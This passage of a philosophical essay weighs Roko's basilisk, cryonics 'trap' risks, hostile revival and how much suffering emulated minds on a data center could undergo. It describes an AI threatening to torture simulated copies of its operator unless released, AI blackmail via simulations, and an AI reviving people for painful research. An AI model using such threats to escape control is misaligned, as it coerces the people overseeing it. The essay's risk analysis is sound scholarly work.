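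A believer could answer that the chances aren't equal, because an AI that wanted to exist would have a motive to punish people who failed to help, while hardly any AI would want to punish its own builders. That is a fair point against the symmetrical version of the objection, but it doesn't settle which AI to help. Rival developers build different systems, and someone who gave everything to one could be punished by another for not helping it. Still, if the believer thought one AI even slightly more likely than its rivals and the punishment large enough, the calculation would favour donating to that one. The objection therefore shows that the threat leaves it unclear which AI to help, but not that giving in is always irrational.

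Refusing to give in to any blackmailer is a more robust answer. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky recommended accepting exchanges that benefit both sides and ignoring threats. If a blackmailer loses one unit by carrying out a threat and gains ten when a victim gives in, threats are profitable only if more than one in 11 victims gives in. If nobody does, the blackmailer gains nothing by making threats and loses by carrying them out.

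Yudkowsky has applied a similar idea to bargaining. Two people must agree on how to divide $10 or both get nothing, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person insists on $6, he would agree slightly less than five times in six. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share.

RationalWiki quotes him as saying that rational agents should ignore blackmail under the decision theories he helped to develop. LessWrong's article is more cautious, and says that nobody has formally defined a world free of blackmail or proved whether agents following such theories would ever give in. People also can't prove their resolve to a machine that doesn't exist yet, which weakens a policy of refusing. But if the machine can't tell whether they will refuse, it can't count on the threat to work, so the blackmail is also less effective.

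Some academic work on the basilisk is about why it fascinates people. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler treats it as an example of implicit religion, a term for secular ideas and practices that serve some of the same functions as religious ones. The story resembles religious doctrine in having an all-powerful judge, a sin of omission, a resurrection and a hell. This resemblance doesn't refute the argument, but it may explain why so many people who reject every premise remember the story.

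### Punishment as desert and punishment as threat

A retributivist and a blackmailer could inflict the same suffering on the same copy for different reasons. The retributivist needs the copy to be guilty, can punish it only as much as the crime deserves, and has a reason to punish even if nobody hears about it. The blackmailer needs somebody to believe in the punishment beforehand. It doesn't matter to him whether the copy is guilty or accurate, or whether it exists at all, and his threats have no natural limit because a worse threat is no harder to make. Roko's AI is purely a blackmailer, since nobody deserves torture for keeping part of their income.

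A government could make a more credible threat than Roko's AI. An 85-year-old dictator has little to fear from life imprisonment, but his neighbours could announce that they will reconstruct anyone who orders a massacre and imprison the reconstruction for a thousand years. They would make the threat before the crime, so it wouldn't depend on an unusual decision theory, and they would have a reason to carry it out because doing so could deter the next dictator. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), societies torment the minds of the dead in simulated hells, partly to keep the living obedient. Physics Today's *Computing hell* (2013) takes up the subject from the novel.

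The dictator might doubt that anyone could rebuild him, or not care about a copy. Even if the threat deterred some massacres, the government would sometimes have to carry it out or fake doing so. Roache notes that few people who judge punishment by its consequences would approve of framing an innocent person for murder, even to deter other murderers. If the reconstruction could feel but was not the dictator, punishing it would be open to the same objection.

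## The trap objection and the fear of hostile revival

People who have committed no crime may still worry about being revived by someone who would mistreat them. Philosophers have discussed this worry mainly in relation to cryonics, whose customers pay $80,000 or more, usually through life insurance, for a chance of revival. Cryonics organisations have frozen hundreds of people, and thousands more plan to be frozen. In *Cryonics* (*Bioethics*, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Story argues that these customers are taking a risk that a popular argument for cryonics leaves out.

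### The argument that there is nothing to lose

Robert Ettinger, a physics instructor and the first serious advocate of cryonics, made that argument in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). At worst, frozen people stay dead, as they would have in the grave, and at best they wake up and enjoy the future. On this view, cryonics is what game theorists call a weakly dominant strategy, one that never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. The bioethicist David Shaw compares the choice to Pascal's wager. Since technology might extend a revived person's life indefinitely, he calls the possible benefits "virtually infinite", which makes the price look trivial.

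Story objects that revival could also be worse than death. He defines a trap as a situation in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person cannot end it. People with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are often in this position, as are prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death. If revival can lead to a trap, cryonics is no longer weakly dominant.

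| | Nobody attempts revival | Revival goes well | Revival leads to a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Dead | Better than death | Worse than death |
| Buried or cremated | Dead | Dead | Dead |

Ettinger thought that anyone who disliked the future could commit suicide or "climb back into the freezer", but people in a trap, by definition, can't do either. Story adds that suicide isn't easy even for people who are free to choose it, so revived people could have lives worse than death even if they weren't trapped. The objection doesn't depend on a controversial view of death. Even Epicurus, who held that death is never bad for us, could agree that living in unrelenting agony is worse than being dead.

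### Which traps are worth worrying about

Story does not count every imaginable trap. He ignores the possibility that we live in a simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. He also ignores a botched revival in which the patient feels only pain and confusion for a few minutes and then dies for good. That is almost the same as never waking up, which Ettinger had already allowed for.

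He takes two other cases seriously. In one, future humans or a superintelligent AI revive someone for painful research and keep the person alive for as long as the research is useful. Intelligent beings are known to harm others when it suits them, and a revived person would be a rare chance to learn about the past. In the other, a technology company uploads the person to a virtual world that runs 10,000 times faster than real time. The person finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company makes money from its residents and won't let them end their lives. It runs the world for 50 calendar years, which the person experiences as 500,000.

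The research case is easier to believe than the virtual world. If running costs rise with speed, as Hanson estimates, the company would pay for 500,000 years of computing. At two dollars an hour, the rate in the lawyer example, that is almost 8.8 billion dollars for one resident. Computing may become far cheaper, and the resident may do valuable work, but a company has no reason to speed up somebody who is only bored. Story (2022), in an earlier essay also called *Cryonics*, used a speedup of 1,000 and got 50,000 years, which would still be dreadful but cost a tenth as much.

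The earlier essay also describes two traps that nobody intends. In the first, freezing has damaged a woman's brain, and advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia. The only important difference between her and the patient who dies after a few minutes is that her doctors are better at keeping people alive. In the second, a revived person can't adjust to an unfamiliar society, which forbids suicide and can enforce the ban.

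Story doesn't say how likely any of this is, and he doesn't need to, because a bet with any realistic chance of a terrible loss is not risk-free. Cryonics could still be a risk worth taking, but showing that requires an estimate of how likely the traps are, because even an unlikely trap can outweigh the benefits if it lasts long enough. Suppose a customer has a 5% chance of 1,000 good years and a 0.01% chance of 500,000 bad ones, and a bad year is as bad as a good year is good. The expected gain is 50 good years and the expected loss is 50 bad ones, so they cancel out even though the trap is 500 times less likely.

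Supporters of cryonics are badly placed to dismiss such small chances as another case of Pascal's mugging, since Ettinger himself argued that even slender odds of a very long good life were worth taking. By the same reasoning, a small chance of a very long bad life is a reason not to sign up.

### From frozen brains to traces

Someone who leaves a large archive of messages and recordings, hoping a future AI will use it to rebuild them, is making Ettinger's bet without being frozen, and Story's objection applies equally. But an imitation can't be trapped, and the person who made the bet suffers only if the reconstruction is that same person brought back.

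Traces also make it harder to avoid the bet. In 2022 Story wrote that a death without cryonic preservation "will certainly not lead to a Trap Situation". This is true if revival requires a preserved brain. If traces are enough, the bottom row of the table is wrong, because a person whose family chose cremation might come back anyway. Cryonics customers sign a contract and pay, whereas almost everyone leaves traces without deciding to. However, most people's traces are probably too thin to bring back anyone they would recognise as themselves.

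### Why revive someone in order to harm them

A commenter in the online discussion *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* asked why anyone would revive the dead without caring about their wishes. A future society or AI that needed minds for some unpleasant task could presumably make new ones that would neither object nor suffer.

Anyone who hopes for a kind revival faces the same question, since a kind society could create new, happy people instead. Turchin answers that people are attached to those who already exist, which is why societies look after the incurably ill even though raising healthy children in their place would be cheaper. A revived woman would miss her parents and want them back, and they would want theirs, so Turchin concludes that everyone who has ever lived should return. Hostile revivers don't have this attachment, so they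 need some other purpose that a new mind would serve poorly.

Revenge is one motive for reviving a particular person, because an avenger wants to punish the actual offender. The offence need not have been considered a crime in the revived person's own time. One participant in the online discussion feared that a society might decide to punish people who had eaten meat.

Curiosity about the past is another motive. A mind designed in 2300 can't tell a historian how people thought in 2026. But a reconstruction made from letters adds little to the letters, so this motive mainly endangers people with well-preserved brains. It also weakens as more people are preserved, because Story's specimen is valuable only while specimens are scarce. Most historians would also learn more from someone who cooperated willingly than from a prisoner. Biologists studying how an old brain responds to damage or disease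 would have more reason to do painful research.

Medical trials seem a more likely source of traps, because somebody has to be the first patient. A new mind would be useless here, since the doctors need to find out whether they can repair a brain damaged by freezing. The Cryonics Society argues that the moral and rational case for restoring a patient is compelling even if the restoration is imperfect. Many customers might agree that it is better to come back with gaps in their memory than to stay dead. But the argument also gives doctors a reason to start before they can be sure the patient's life will be worth living.

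A contributor to *Survey*, a forum thread of plausible stories in which cryonics works but turns out badly, described how such a patient might suffer even though nobody wishes her harm. Nerve damage leaves her in terrible pain and unable to speak, while treatments for ageing keep her alive almost indefinitely. When doctors can repair her brain, they can't restore her memories. Another contributor thought this not much worse than death, because she could still choose to die. She may be able to after the repair, but for all the years before it she can't tell anyone what she wants.

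People could carelessly make reconstructed minds suffer for trivial purposes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering caused as a side effect of pursuing other goals from suffering inflicted deliberately. A participant in the online discussion gave small-scale examples of the first kind. If anyone could download scanned brains, children might run them while learning to program simulations, hobbyists might test poker software on them, and a search company might make one read every page on the internet to help rank the results. AI programs could now do the last two jobs without a scanned brain. But the suggestion that people would make new minds instead is weakest in cases of carelessness, because a careless user takes whatever file is available, and designing a mind is more work than downloading one.

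Finally, a revived person could be held hostage. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an AI might create conscious simulations and threaten to mistreat them to blackmail people outside. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that someone could imprison, copy and abuse digital minds inside a computer without anyone noticing, and that pirating such a mind may amount to kidnapping. Newly created minds would work as hostages against people who care about all suffering equally, but most people care more about their own families, so a widow would do more to protect her husband than to protect a stranger. By the same reasoning, a man who has been frozen for 300 years would be a poor hostage, because everyone who loved him would be dead.

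Turchin's *Back to the Future* describes a version of the threat that doesn't involve relatives. An AI confined to a computer tells its operator that it has made a million copies of him and will torture them all unless he lets it out. If he believes this, he can't be sure that he isn't one of the copies.

Power over the dead could also do some good. In an abstract reproduced in *CryoRisks* (2024), the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli argues that this power would give influential people today a reason to care about future generations. A minister who expects to wake up in 2200 has a selfish interest in what the world will be like then and in how its people will remember her. The incentive is strongest if she believes they might treat her badly.

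### Whether a society able to revive people would be kind

One reply to Story is that a society advanced enough to rebuild a brain would probably also be morally advanced. Story answers that this may be true but nobody can know it, and that even kind societies can trap people. A virtual world might ban suicide for good reasons, and the ban might help nearly all its residents but trap a revived person who is very different from them.

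Thau also discusses the danger in *Cryonics for all?* (2020), which asks whether governments should subsidise, encourage or even require cryonics. Thau argues for such policies, yet Story recommends Thau's replies to the hope of moral progress as more ingenious than his own. *The stakes of deathlessness*, from the Oxford humanities centre TORCH, criticises cryonics for relying on a history of the whole species in which the world only gets better, more peaceful and more stable. Even if that history is accurate on average, a frozen person would wake up in one country under one government, where conditions could be worse than the average.

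The optimists have a stronger argument than moral progress, which is that most disasters would prevent revival altogether, and the customer would stay dead, as Ettinger said. A frozen body needs someone to keep topping up its liquid nitrogen, perhaps for centuries, and a society that collapses or stops caring about the dead will let it thaw. The specialists surveyed for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentioned several such disasters, including regulators closing biostasis organisations down, terrorist attacks on them, and later generations with other priorities. One respondent expected AI to take control before revival became possible, and did not expect it to revive anyone.

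This protection fails if control changes hands suddenly. Respondents also feared that governments might seize the organisations' assets, which could give them the bodies while they are still preserved. The protection also doesn't help much with traces, which can survive neglect in many places at once.

Another reply is that the living face the same danger. The person who started the online discussion noted that someone could also force a fate worse than death on people who never signed up for cryonics, or prolong their lives against their will. If a hostile AI took over next year, it would find billions of working brains, which would be easier to use than frozen ones. Cryonics therefore adds little to the risk from disasters within a customer's lifetime. But a natural lifespan limits living people's exposure to a few more decades, and they can flee, fight back or kill themselves if they see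 the danger coming. Someone who stays frozen until 2400 is exposed for several more centuries and can't react to anything that happens during that time.

### A clause that ends preservation

The discussion's opening post proposes that customers list, before death, the circumstances in which they would rather not be revived, such as a hostile AI about to emerge or a dictator's army about to conquer the world. If the cryonics organisation saw one of these circumstances approaching, it would take the customer's body out of storage, making revival impossible.

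A commenter objected that the worst revivers would ignore anyone's instructions. That is a good objection to a request not to be revived, but the proposal doesn't depend on the revivers' cooperation. The organisation already looking after the body carries out the clause before the body passes to anyone else.

The clause works only against dangers that arrive slowly and visibly. An AI that turned on people without warning would leave no time to act. The organisation might also lose the legal right to destroy bodies, or misread an instruction written centuries earlier in a language nobody speaks any more. A company short of money could abuse vague wording by deciding that the future looked threatening and stopping payment for nitrogen.

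False alarms are at least as serious a problem. If there had been any patients in October 1962, a clause triggered by the threat of nuclear war might have destroyed them all, although the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. A clause triggered by a mere possibility would take effect in almost any century, but waiting for certainty may delay it until too late. A commenter who saw this difficulty recommended postponing revival until things improve instead of ending preservation. The patient could then still be revived in a good future, but whoever takes over in the meantime would have access to the body.

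It is also unclear whether anyone can make such a choice sensibly. Another commenter compared the clause to assisted suicide for a person who is not ill or in pain and has only a vague idea of what they are refusing. Story makes a related argument against hopes of a good revival. He argues that living in the distant future would probably change a person's preferences and goals, so nobody can judge beforehand how good it would be for them, just as someone in 400 BCE couldn't have judged life in the United States today. The same ignorance makes it hard to list the worlds in which one would rather be dead. It matters less in extreme cases, because a customer can know that she doesn't want to be tortured in 2400 without understanding the culture of that time.

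### Turchin's rescue by numbers

Turchin suggests that people who fear a torturing AI can take comfort because kind AIs could revive people far more often than hostile ones. If so, a revived person would be much more likely to have been revived by a kind AI.

The risk of hostile revival depends on how many copies each AI runs, as well as how many AIs are hostile. A kind reviver usually has reason to wake only one copy of a dead woman, since her family wants just one of her back, but a hostile reviver may want as many as possible. If there are a thousand kind revivers and one hostile one, and each kind reviver wakes a single copy while the hostile one runs a million, the hostile reviver controls about 99.9% of her copies.

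Turchin therefore wants kind AIs to make enormous numbers of copies too. *Back to the Future* explains how this is supposed to rescue a person whom a hostile AI is already torturing, even in another universe that no signal can reach. A kind AI creates 1,000 minds that remember the victim's pain up to the present moment but whose pain is now stopping. Turchin holds that a later state of mind continues an earlier one if it remembers it, even without a physical connection between them. On this view, the victim has 1,001 continuations, only one of which is still in pain. If she reasons as if she were equally likely to become any of them, she should expect relief with a probability of 99.9%. Creating just one new copy per step would also work. The victim's chance of still being with the torturer would halve each time, reaching 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

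A kind AI can't observe victims in other universes, so it would have to create continuations for every possible victim. Turchin proposes dividing this work at random among kind AIs across many universes. The plan also requires kind AIs to have far more computing power in total than hostile ones. Turchin thinks they would, because a torturing AI would result only from an unlikely mistake, such as a minus sign in place of a plus in its goals.

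As further evidence, he points out that most people are not in agony now. If 99% of all minds were in torment, a randomly chosen mind would have only a 1% chance of not being in torment. But if half of all minds were in torment, the chance would be 50%, so this observation can't rule out a universe in which torment is very common.

Even if all of that is right, the plan does nothing to the torturer's computer. At the next moment it still contains a mind that remembers everything the victim remembers and is in just as much pain. On Parfit's view, the victim has the same sort of reason to care about each of her continuations, including that one. All 1,001 outcomes happen, so she can't treat the plan as a near-certain chance of escape. The kind AI has created 1,000 relieved people without reducing the number who are suffering.

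Turchin acknowledges several dangers. Copying minds in pain might add to total suffering, so he revised the plan to start the copies only as the pain ends. A hostile AI could devote a whole universe's resources to one victim chosen at random, and might then outdo its rivals. Winning the contest could take nearly all the resources of the observable universe, which kind AIs could otherwise use for happier lives. He still suggests that a person in agony could reasonably give the plan a 10 to 50% chance of working. That seems high for a plan that depends on a disputed theory of identity, a disputed way of reasoning about probability and the existence of every possible universe.

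### Whether refusing revival makes it worse

Turchin also argues that people who refuse revival because they fear a hostile AI increase their chances of being revived by one, since only kind revivers would respect the refusal.

Suppose a woman has a million equally likely futures. Someone kind revives her in 9,000 of them and someone hostile in 700. Now suppose she records that she doesn't want anyone to revive her.

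| | She allows revival | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with kind revival | 9,000 | 0 |
| Futures with hostile revival | 700 | 700 |
| Futures with no revival | 990,300 | 999,300 |
| Hostile share of all revivals | 7% | 100% |

As Turchin says, her refusal raises the share of her possible revivals that are hostile from 7% to 100%. But the number of hostile futures doesn't change, so her overall chance of hostile revival is 0.07% whether or not she refuses.

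One argument for the share is that she will never experience the futures in which she stays dead. If she experiences anything after her death, it will be because people who ignored her wishes revived her. The argument is stronger for someone who, like Turchin, believes in many universes. If every possible future happens, she is certain to wake up in some of them, and the share describes what she should expect when she does.

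The share of revivals that are hostile can mislead her because her decision also changes how many revivals there are. Suppose two treatments are each given to 1,000 patients. With the first, 999 die painlessly and one survives in permanent agony. With the second, 500 die painlessly, 450 recover and 50 survive in permanent agony. Every survivor of the first treatment is in agony, compared with a tenth of the survivors of the second. Yet a patient who cares only about avoiding agony should choose the first, because its risk of agony is 1 in 1,000 rather than 50 in 1,000. Other patients might reasonably prefer the second for its 45% chance of recovery, despite its greater risk of agony.

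The number is therefore the better guide to whether to allow revival. The share is useful for deciding how to prepare in case revival happens. This changes little if there are many universes. If all million futures are real, 700 versions of the woman suffer whatever she decides, and her refusal only determines whether another 9,000 live happily.

Measured by the number of hostile revivals, the danger in this example is the same whether or not she refuses. Refusal prevents the 9,000 kind revivals, which is no loss to her if she doesn't want to come back at all. But if she would welcome a kind revival and refuses only out of fear, she gives it up without gaining any protection.

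In practice, a refusal could provide some protection. If she also declines cryonics, hostile revivers who need an intact brain can't revive her. Suppose 600 of the 700 need one. The hostile share of her revivals would still be 100%, but the number of revivals would fall to 100. Some of the people who might harm her may also be careless rather than malicious, such as doctors running early trials or a company looking for cheap test subjects. They might obey a refusal that the law enforced.

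More troublingly, Turchin thinks that because refusing out of fear defeats its own purpose, a kind AI probably shouldn't take such a refusal literally and should work out what the person would have wanted if she had known the odds. For people who wanted to die, he even suggests dividing the mind into a part that wants to live and a part that doesn't, and switching off the second. If the woman misunderstood the odds, there might be a case for setting her refusal aside. But if she knew the odds, based her decision on them and still said no, the AI has no mistake to correct.

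## How much suffering one holder of copies could cause

In Turchin's contest between kind and hostile AIs, the side with more computing power can run more copies. Similarly, a person who got hold of a reconstruction that can feel could run only as many copies as his hardware allowed, so the amount of hardware he has gives a rough idea of how much harm he could do.

### One large data center for one year

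The number of years of experience a data center can produce in a calendar year is its computing power divided by the power one mind needs to run at normal speed. A site that can run 1,000 minds at normal speed can produce 1,000 years of experience a year. The holder could instead run ten minds at 100 times normal speed, or one at 1,000 times, which would keep the total the same but concentrate it in fewer victims, each of whom would suffer for longer.

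Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing power of any AI data center. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2* that the site can perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second, has 946 megawatts of electric power for its computing hardware and cost $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a site in Indiana with more electric power, 1,037 megawatts, but about a quarter less computing power.

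Nobody knows how much computation a mind needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

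Those figures are for software that matches the brain's performance by any method. Copying the workings of a particular brain would probably take more computing power. An emulation that reproduces the electrical pulses of every neuron might need about 10^18 operations a second. A more detailed one might divide the neurons into 10^15 small compartments and perform 1,000 operations on each 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10^22 operations a second.

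| Operations a second per mind | Minds at normal speed (also years of experience per calendar year) | Minds at a speed-up of 1,000 | Construction cost per mind at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 220 million | 220,000 | $163 |
| 10^15 | 2.2 million | 2,200 | $16,300 |
| 10^17 | 22,000 | 22 | $1.6 million |
| 10^18 | 2,200 | 2 | $16 million |
| 10^22 | 0.22 | 0 | $163 billion |

If running a mind at full speed takes 10^15 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could run more minds than there are people in America's prisons and jails. If it takes 10^22 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 couldn't run even one at full speed, and a single mind running on it would experience about 80 days per calendar year.

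A cruder method gives lower numbers. If each chip, with its share of the server, uses 1.4 kilowatts and performs 10^15 operations a second, 946 megawatts can run about 676,000 chips. That is enough for 676,000 minds at 10^15 operations a second each, or about 700 at 10^18. Epoch AI's figure is a little over three times as high, partly because Colossus 2 has newer chips that do more work per watt, and partly because Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that suits AI training. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Nvidia's H100 chip at almost 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second. The chip performs only about half as many with 16-bit numbers. If simulated neurons need the more precise format, the lower estimates are more realistic.

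### Memory, distance and feeling

Both methods assume that the chips are always busy, but chips often have to wait for data. Carlsmith sets this problem aside, but notes that one researcher who simulated a brain-sized network would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. The researcher didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the network's anatomy at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat memory and the links between chips as possible bottlenecks.

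Colossus 2 has roughly 440,000 chips. If each has 250 gigabytes of fast memory, the site can store 110,000 terabytes, which is enough for 11 brains of that size rather than 2,200. The holder could still produce 2,200 years of experience per calendar year by running the 11 at 200 times normal speed, if the chips could fetch data fast enough. The site could also hold more brains if they were copies of one person, because the copies might share one record of their wiring and need extra space only for what each had learned since being copied.

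Running many victims slowly is much easier than running one extremely fast, because the distance between chips limits the speed-up. Neurons work on a scale of about a millisecond. Roache's thousand-year sentence assumes a million-fold speed-up, at which a simulated millisecond would last a billionth of a second. Light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. Even a mind that needs 10^15 operations a second at normal speed would occupy nearly half of Colossus 2 when sped up this much, and chips in different parts of a building could not exchange signals quickly enough.

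The calculation also counts minds without establishing that they can suffer. If consciousness requires a living body, the number of victims is zero in every row of the table. Even if functionalism is correct, the minds that need the least computation are the least certain to suffer, because a program that does a thousandth of the brain's work might not reproduce feeling.

One site also would not come close to causing an s-risk. By common estimates, about 117 billion people have been born. If they lived for 20 years on average, humanity has had some 2.3 trillion years of experience, and Colossus 2 would take about a million years to produce as much at 10^15 operations per mind. Most of those years were not agony. If one in a hundred was, a site full of tortured minds would match that agony in a little over 10,000 years, though it would take longer if animal suffering were included.

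Larger sites could do it sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, in less than 12 years one site could produce 2.3 trillion years of experience annually. But the report also says that the record for electric power doubles every ten months. After 12 years of that, the site would need over 15,000 gigawatts, more than four times what the world now generates. Suffering on the scale of an s-risk would therefore require much more efficient computers, a very long time or resources from beyond Earth.

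### Cruelty without the old limits

One site could still be worse than any prison that has ever existed. A torturer with human victims has to stop when they die, but someone holding an emulation can continue for as long as somebody pays for the electricity. If the emulation breaks down, the holder can restore it from a saved file. He can add a victim by copying the file again, without having to arrest or transport anyone.

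He would also need far less help. A prison camp depends on guards, clerks, drivers and cooks, any of whom might refuse an order, help someone escape or testify years later. A data center needs electricians and engineers, but they maintain the chips and cooling and don't need to know what the programs do. One person with access could start the program, and it would keep running without relying on anyone who might refuse to continue.

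Outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Epoch AI finds data centers in satellite photographs by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, but says it sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. Several users may share one facility, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A tormentor who rented 1% of Colossus 2 could run 22,000 minds at 10^15 operations a second each while other users ran ordinary work on the rest.

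The expense of hardware would still limit how many copies one person could run, and the hardware's owner could cut off a customer who rents it. A tormentor who wants to enjoy the suffering could also pay attention to only a few victims, so he would get little more pleasure from having two million.

However, some people who want others to suffer don't want to watch. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler 2025) defines sadism as wanting there to be more suffering for its own sake, at least in some circumstances. This includes people who think that certain others deserve to suffer and who take no pleasure in it. Someone like that could leave the program running unattended, and would have a reason to use the whole site.

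### Malice and indifference

Writers on s-risks worry at least as much about suffering that nobody wants. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor examine how a superintelligent AI could cause or prevent such suffering. An AI indifferent to suffering might create sentient workers if they were slightly more useful than non-sentient ones. It might also simulate the Earth's past for research, which would recreate the dead, or rough likenesses of them, along with their wars and diseases.

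In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann uses the term incidental suffering for suffering that arises as a side effect, and agential suffering for deliberate harm. He also considers natural suffering, such as that of wild animals on other planets, if life exists there.

Incidental suffering is probably more likely, because indifference is much more common than cruelty. Factory farms kill enormous numbers of animals every year, although hardly any farmer or customer wants the animals to suffer. But a malicious holder does more harm with the same hardware. If a company runs a billion minds for profit and one in a thousand is in agony, a sadist who runs two million minds, all in agony, causes twice as much agony with 0.2% as many minds. The company might also get rid of the pain if happier workers were more productive, whereas the sadist would use any improvement in technology to make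 the pain worse.

Althaus and Baumann's work on malevolent people, described next, connects both kinds of harm. A ruthless leader could cause suffering on purpose or by ignoring warnings about an AI he was in a hurry to use.

### Malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe dangerous personalities in terms of four overlapping traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own gain. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and impulsive and feel no guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. Everyone has these traits to some degree. Many people, for example, enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed. Althaus and Baumann are concerned about the few people who have at least some of the traits to an extreme degree.

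Althaus and Baumann draw their main evidence from dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer later said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann ask what such a man might do if he had an obedient superintelligent AI and could upload his own mind. He might rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him.

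The historical evidence is suggestive, but it can't show how much of the killing these leaders' personalities caused. Researchers can't test the personalities of dead dictators, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Economic collapse and extreme ideologies also played a part. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge all this, and are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen the conditions, such as war and political extremism, that make future catastrophes more likely.

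Psychological studies have a different weakness. Many of the psychopaths in them are prisoners, who got caught, often because they were impulsive. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be cruel and manipulative but also self-controlled, so that they avoid both prison and diagnosis. Because such people could easily lie on a questionnaire or in an interview, the two researchers suggest developing tests that are harder to cheat, for instance by asking former colleagues what the person is like. *What is malevolence?* adds that these people are also hard to recognise because many observers don't realise that someone with dark traits can have moral convictions.

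None of this research measures how many people would torture a digital mind. Scoring high for sadism on a questionnaire is far less extreme than renting a data center to torment strangers. In *Understanding Sadism*, Buhler (2025) argues that some people genuinely prefer more suffering under certain conditions. But in the other essay, Buhler considers it very unlikely by default that anyone would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism.

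### People who want a hell

A recent survey suggests that moral conviction could be a more common motive than pleasure. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports the answers of 1,084 people in six countries. Researchers asked them whether people should create hell, if it didn't already exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain and what share of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% agreed with creating hell, answered "forever" when asked how long the pain should last, and put the share at 1% or more. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25% gave all three answers.

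Because respondents had to give three consistent answers, careless clicking can't easily explain the result. But the samples were small. If the researchers divided respondents equally among the countries, each had about 180, and 12% of those is about 22 people. It is also easy to condemn unnamed evil people in a survey. Many respondents might change their minds if they had to choose the victims or listen to them.

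One percent of humanity is a little over 80 million people. Fewer than 40 sites like Colossus 2 could run a copy of each person if a mind requires 10^15 operations a second, but it would take almost 40,000 sites if a mind requires 10^18.

People who believe that others deserve torment might also be harder to stop than sadists. A ruler who tortures for pleasure usually has to hide it or find an excuse, and he may disgust the people around him, while a movement that believes in deserved torment can recruit openly. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also concludes that making AI obey its users would not prevent the worst outcomes, because the user could be a fanatic.

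### Whether tiny probabilities should guide choices

Critics can object that this gives far too much weight to something that will probably never happen. For a single holder to torture millions of copies, someone must first learn to make digital minds, those minds must be able to feel, a malicious person must gain control of them, and nobody must stop that person. As in Pascal's mugging, the number of potential victims is so large that the danger can still seem to outweigh every ordinary problem. If people reasoned like this, they would neglect malaria and poverty to focus on whichever imagined disaster could have the most victims.

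One reply is that the probability isn't tiny. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people build digital minds that can feel, a 10% chance that a malicious group then gains control of many of them, and a 5% chance that nobody stops the group before it does enormous harm. The chance of all three is 0.15%, or about one in 670. These figures are guesses, but governments and householders routinely prepare for risks of that size, so someone can take this risk seriously while dismissing the one-in-a-trillion threat to the paperclips.

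Another reply is that vast suffering could come about in many ways, so the chance of at least one happening may not be small, even if each is improbable. With ten independent routes at 1% each, that chance is 9.6%. But these routes aren't independent, because they all require digital minds that can feel. If digital minds can't, then sadists, indifferent companies and simulators of history can't make them suffer, so the combined chance could be much closer to 1% than to 10%.

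Some people would ignore any risk below a fixed level, such as one in a million. This rule protects them from Pascal's mugger but works badly when many people each contribute a little to the same danger. If each of 1,000 companies had a one in two million chance of letting a tormentor in, the rule would allow every company to ignore its own risk, even though the chance that at least one would let a tormentor in is about one in 2,000.

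A kind holder could also give 2.2 million happy years a year to the same number of minds, and kind people are more common than sadists. Someone who values happiness as much as they dislike suffering may therefore expect digital minds to do more good than harm overall, and care most that there is a future at all. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture will prioritize preventing the worst cases. More careful probability estimates won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh happiness against suffering.

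Buhler raises the more practical difficulty that an attempt to reduce the risk may increase it. If hardly anyone would think of torturing copies unprompted, warnings could give people the idea. Efforts to reduce sadism could also have unforeseen side effects. When a danger is remote and nobody can test a remedy, a person may have no good reason to believe that an action helps, however much is at stake.

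This objection has less force against measures that would be worthwhile anyway. Keeping cruel and manipulative people out of high office and protecting powerful computers from thieves would both prevent harm even if nobody ever built a digital mind. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, says it "sometimes" recommends working on the problem but knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

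### How little the total depends on the dead

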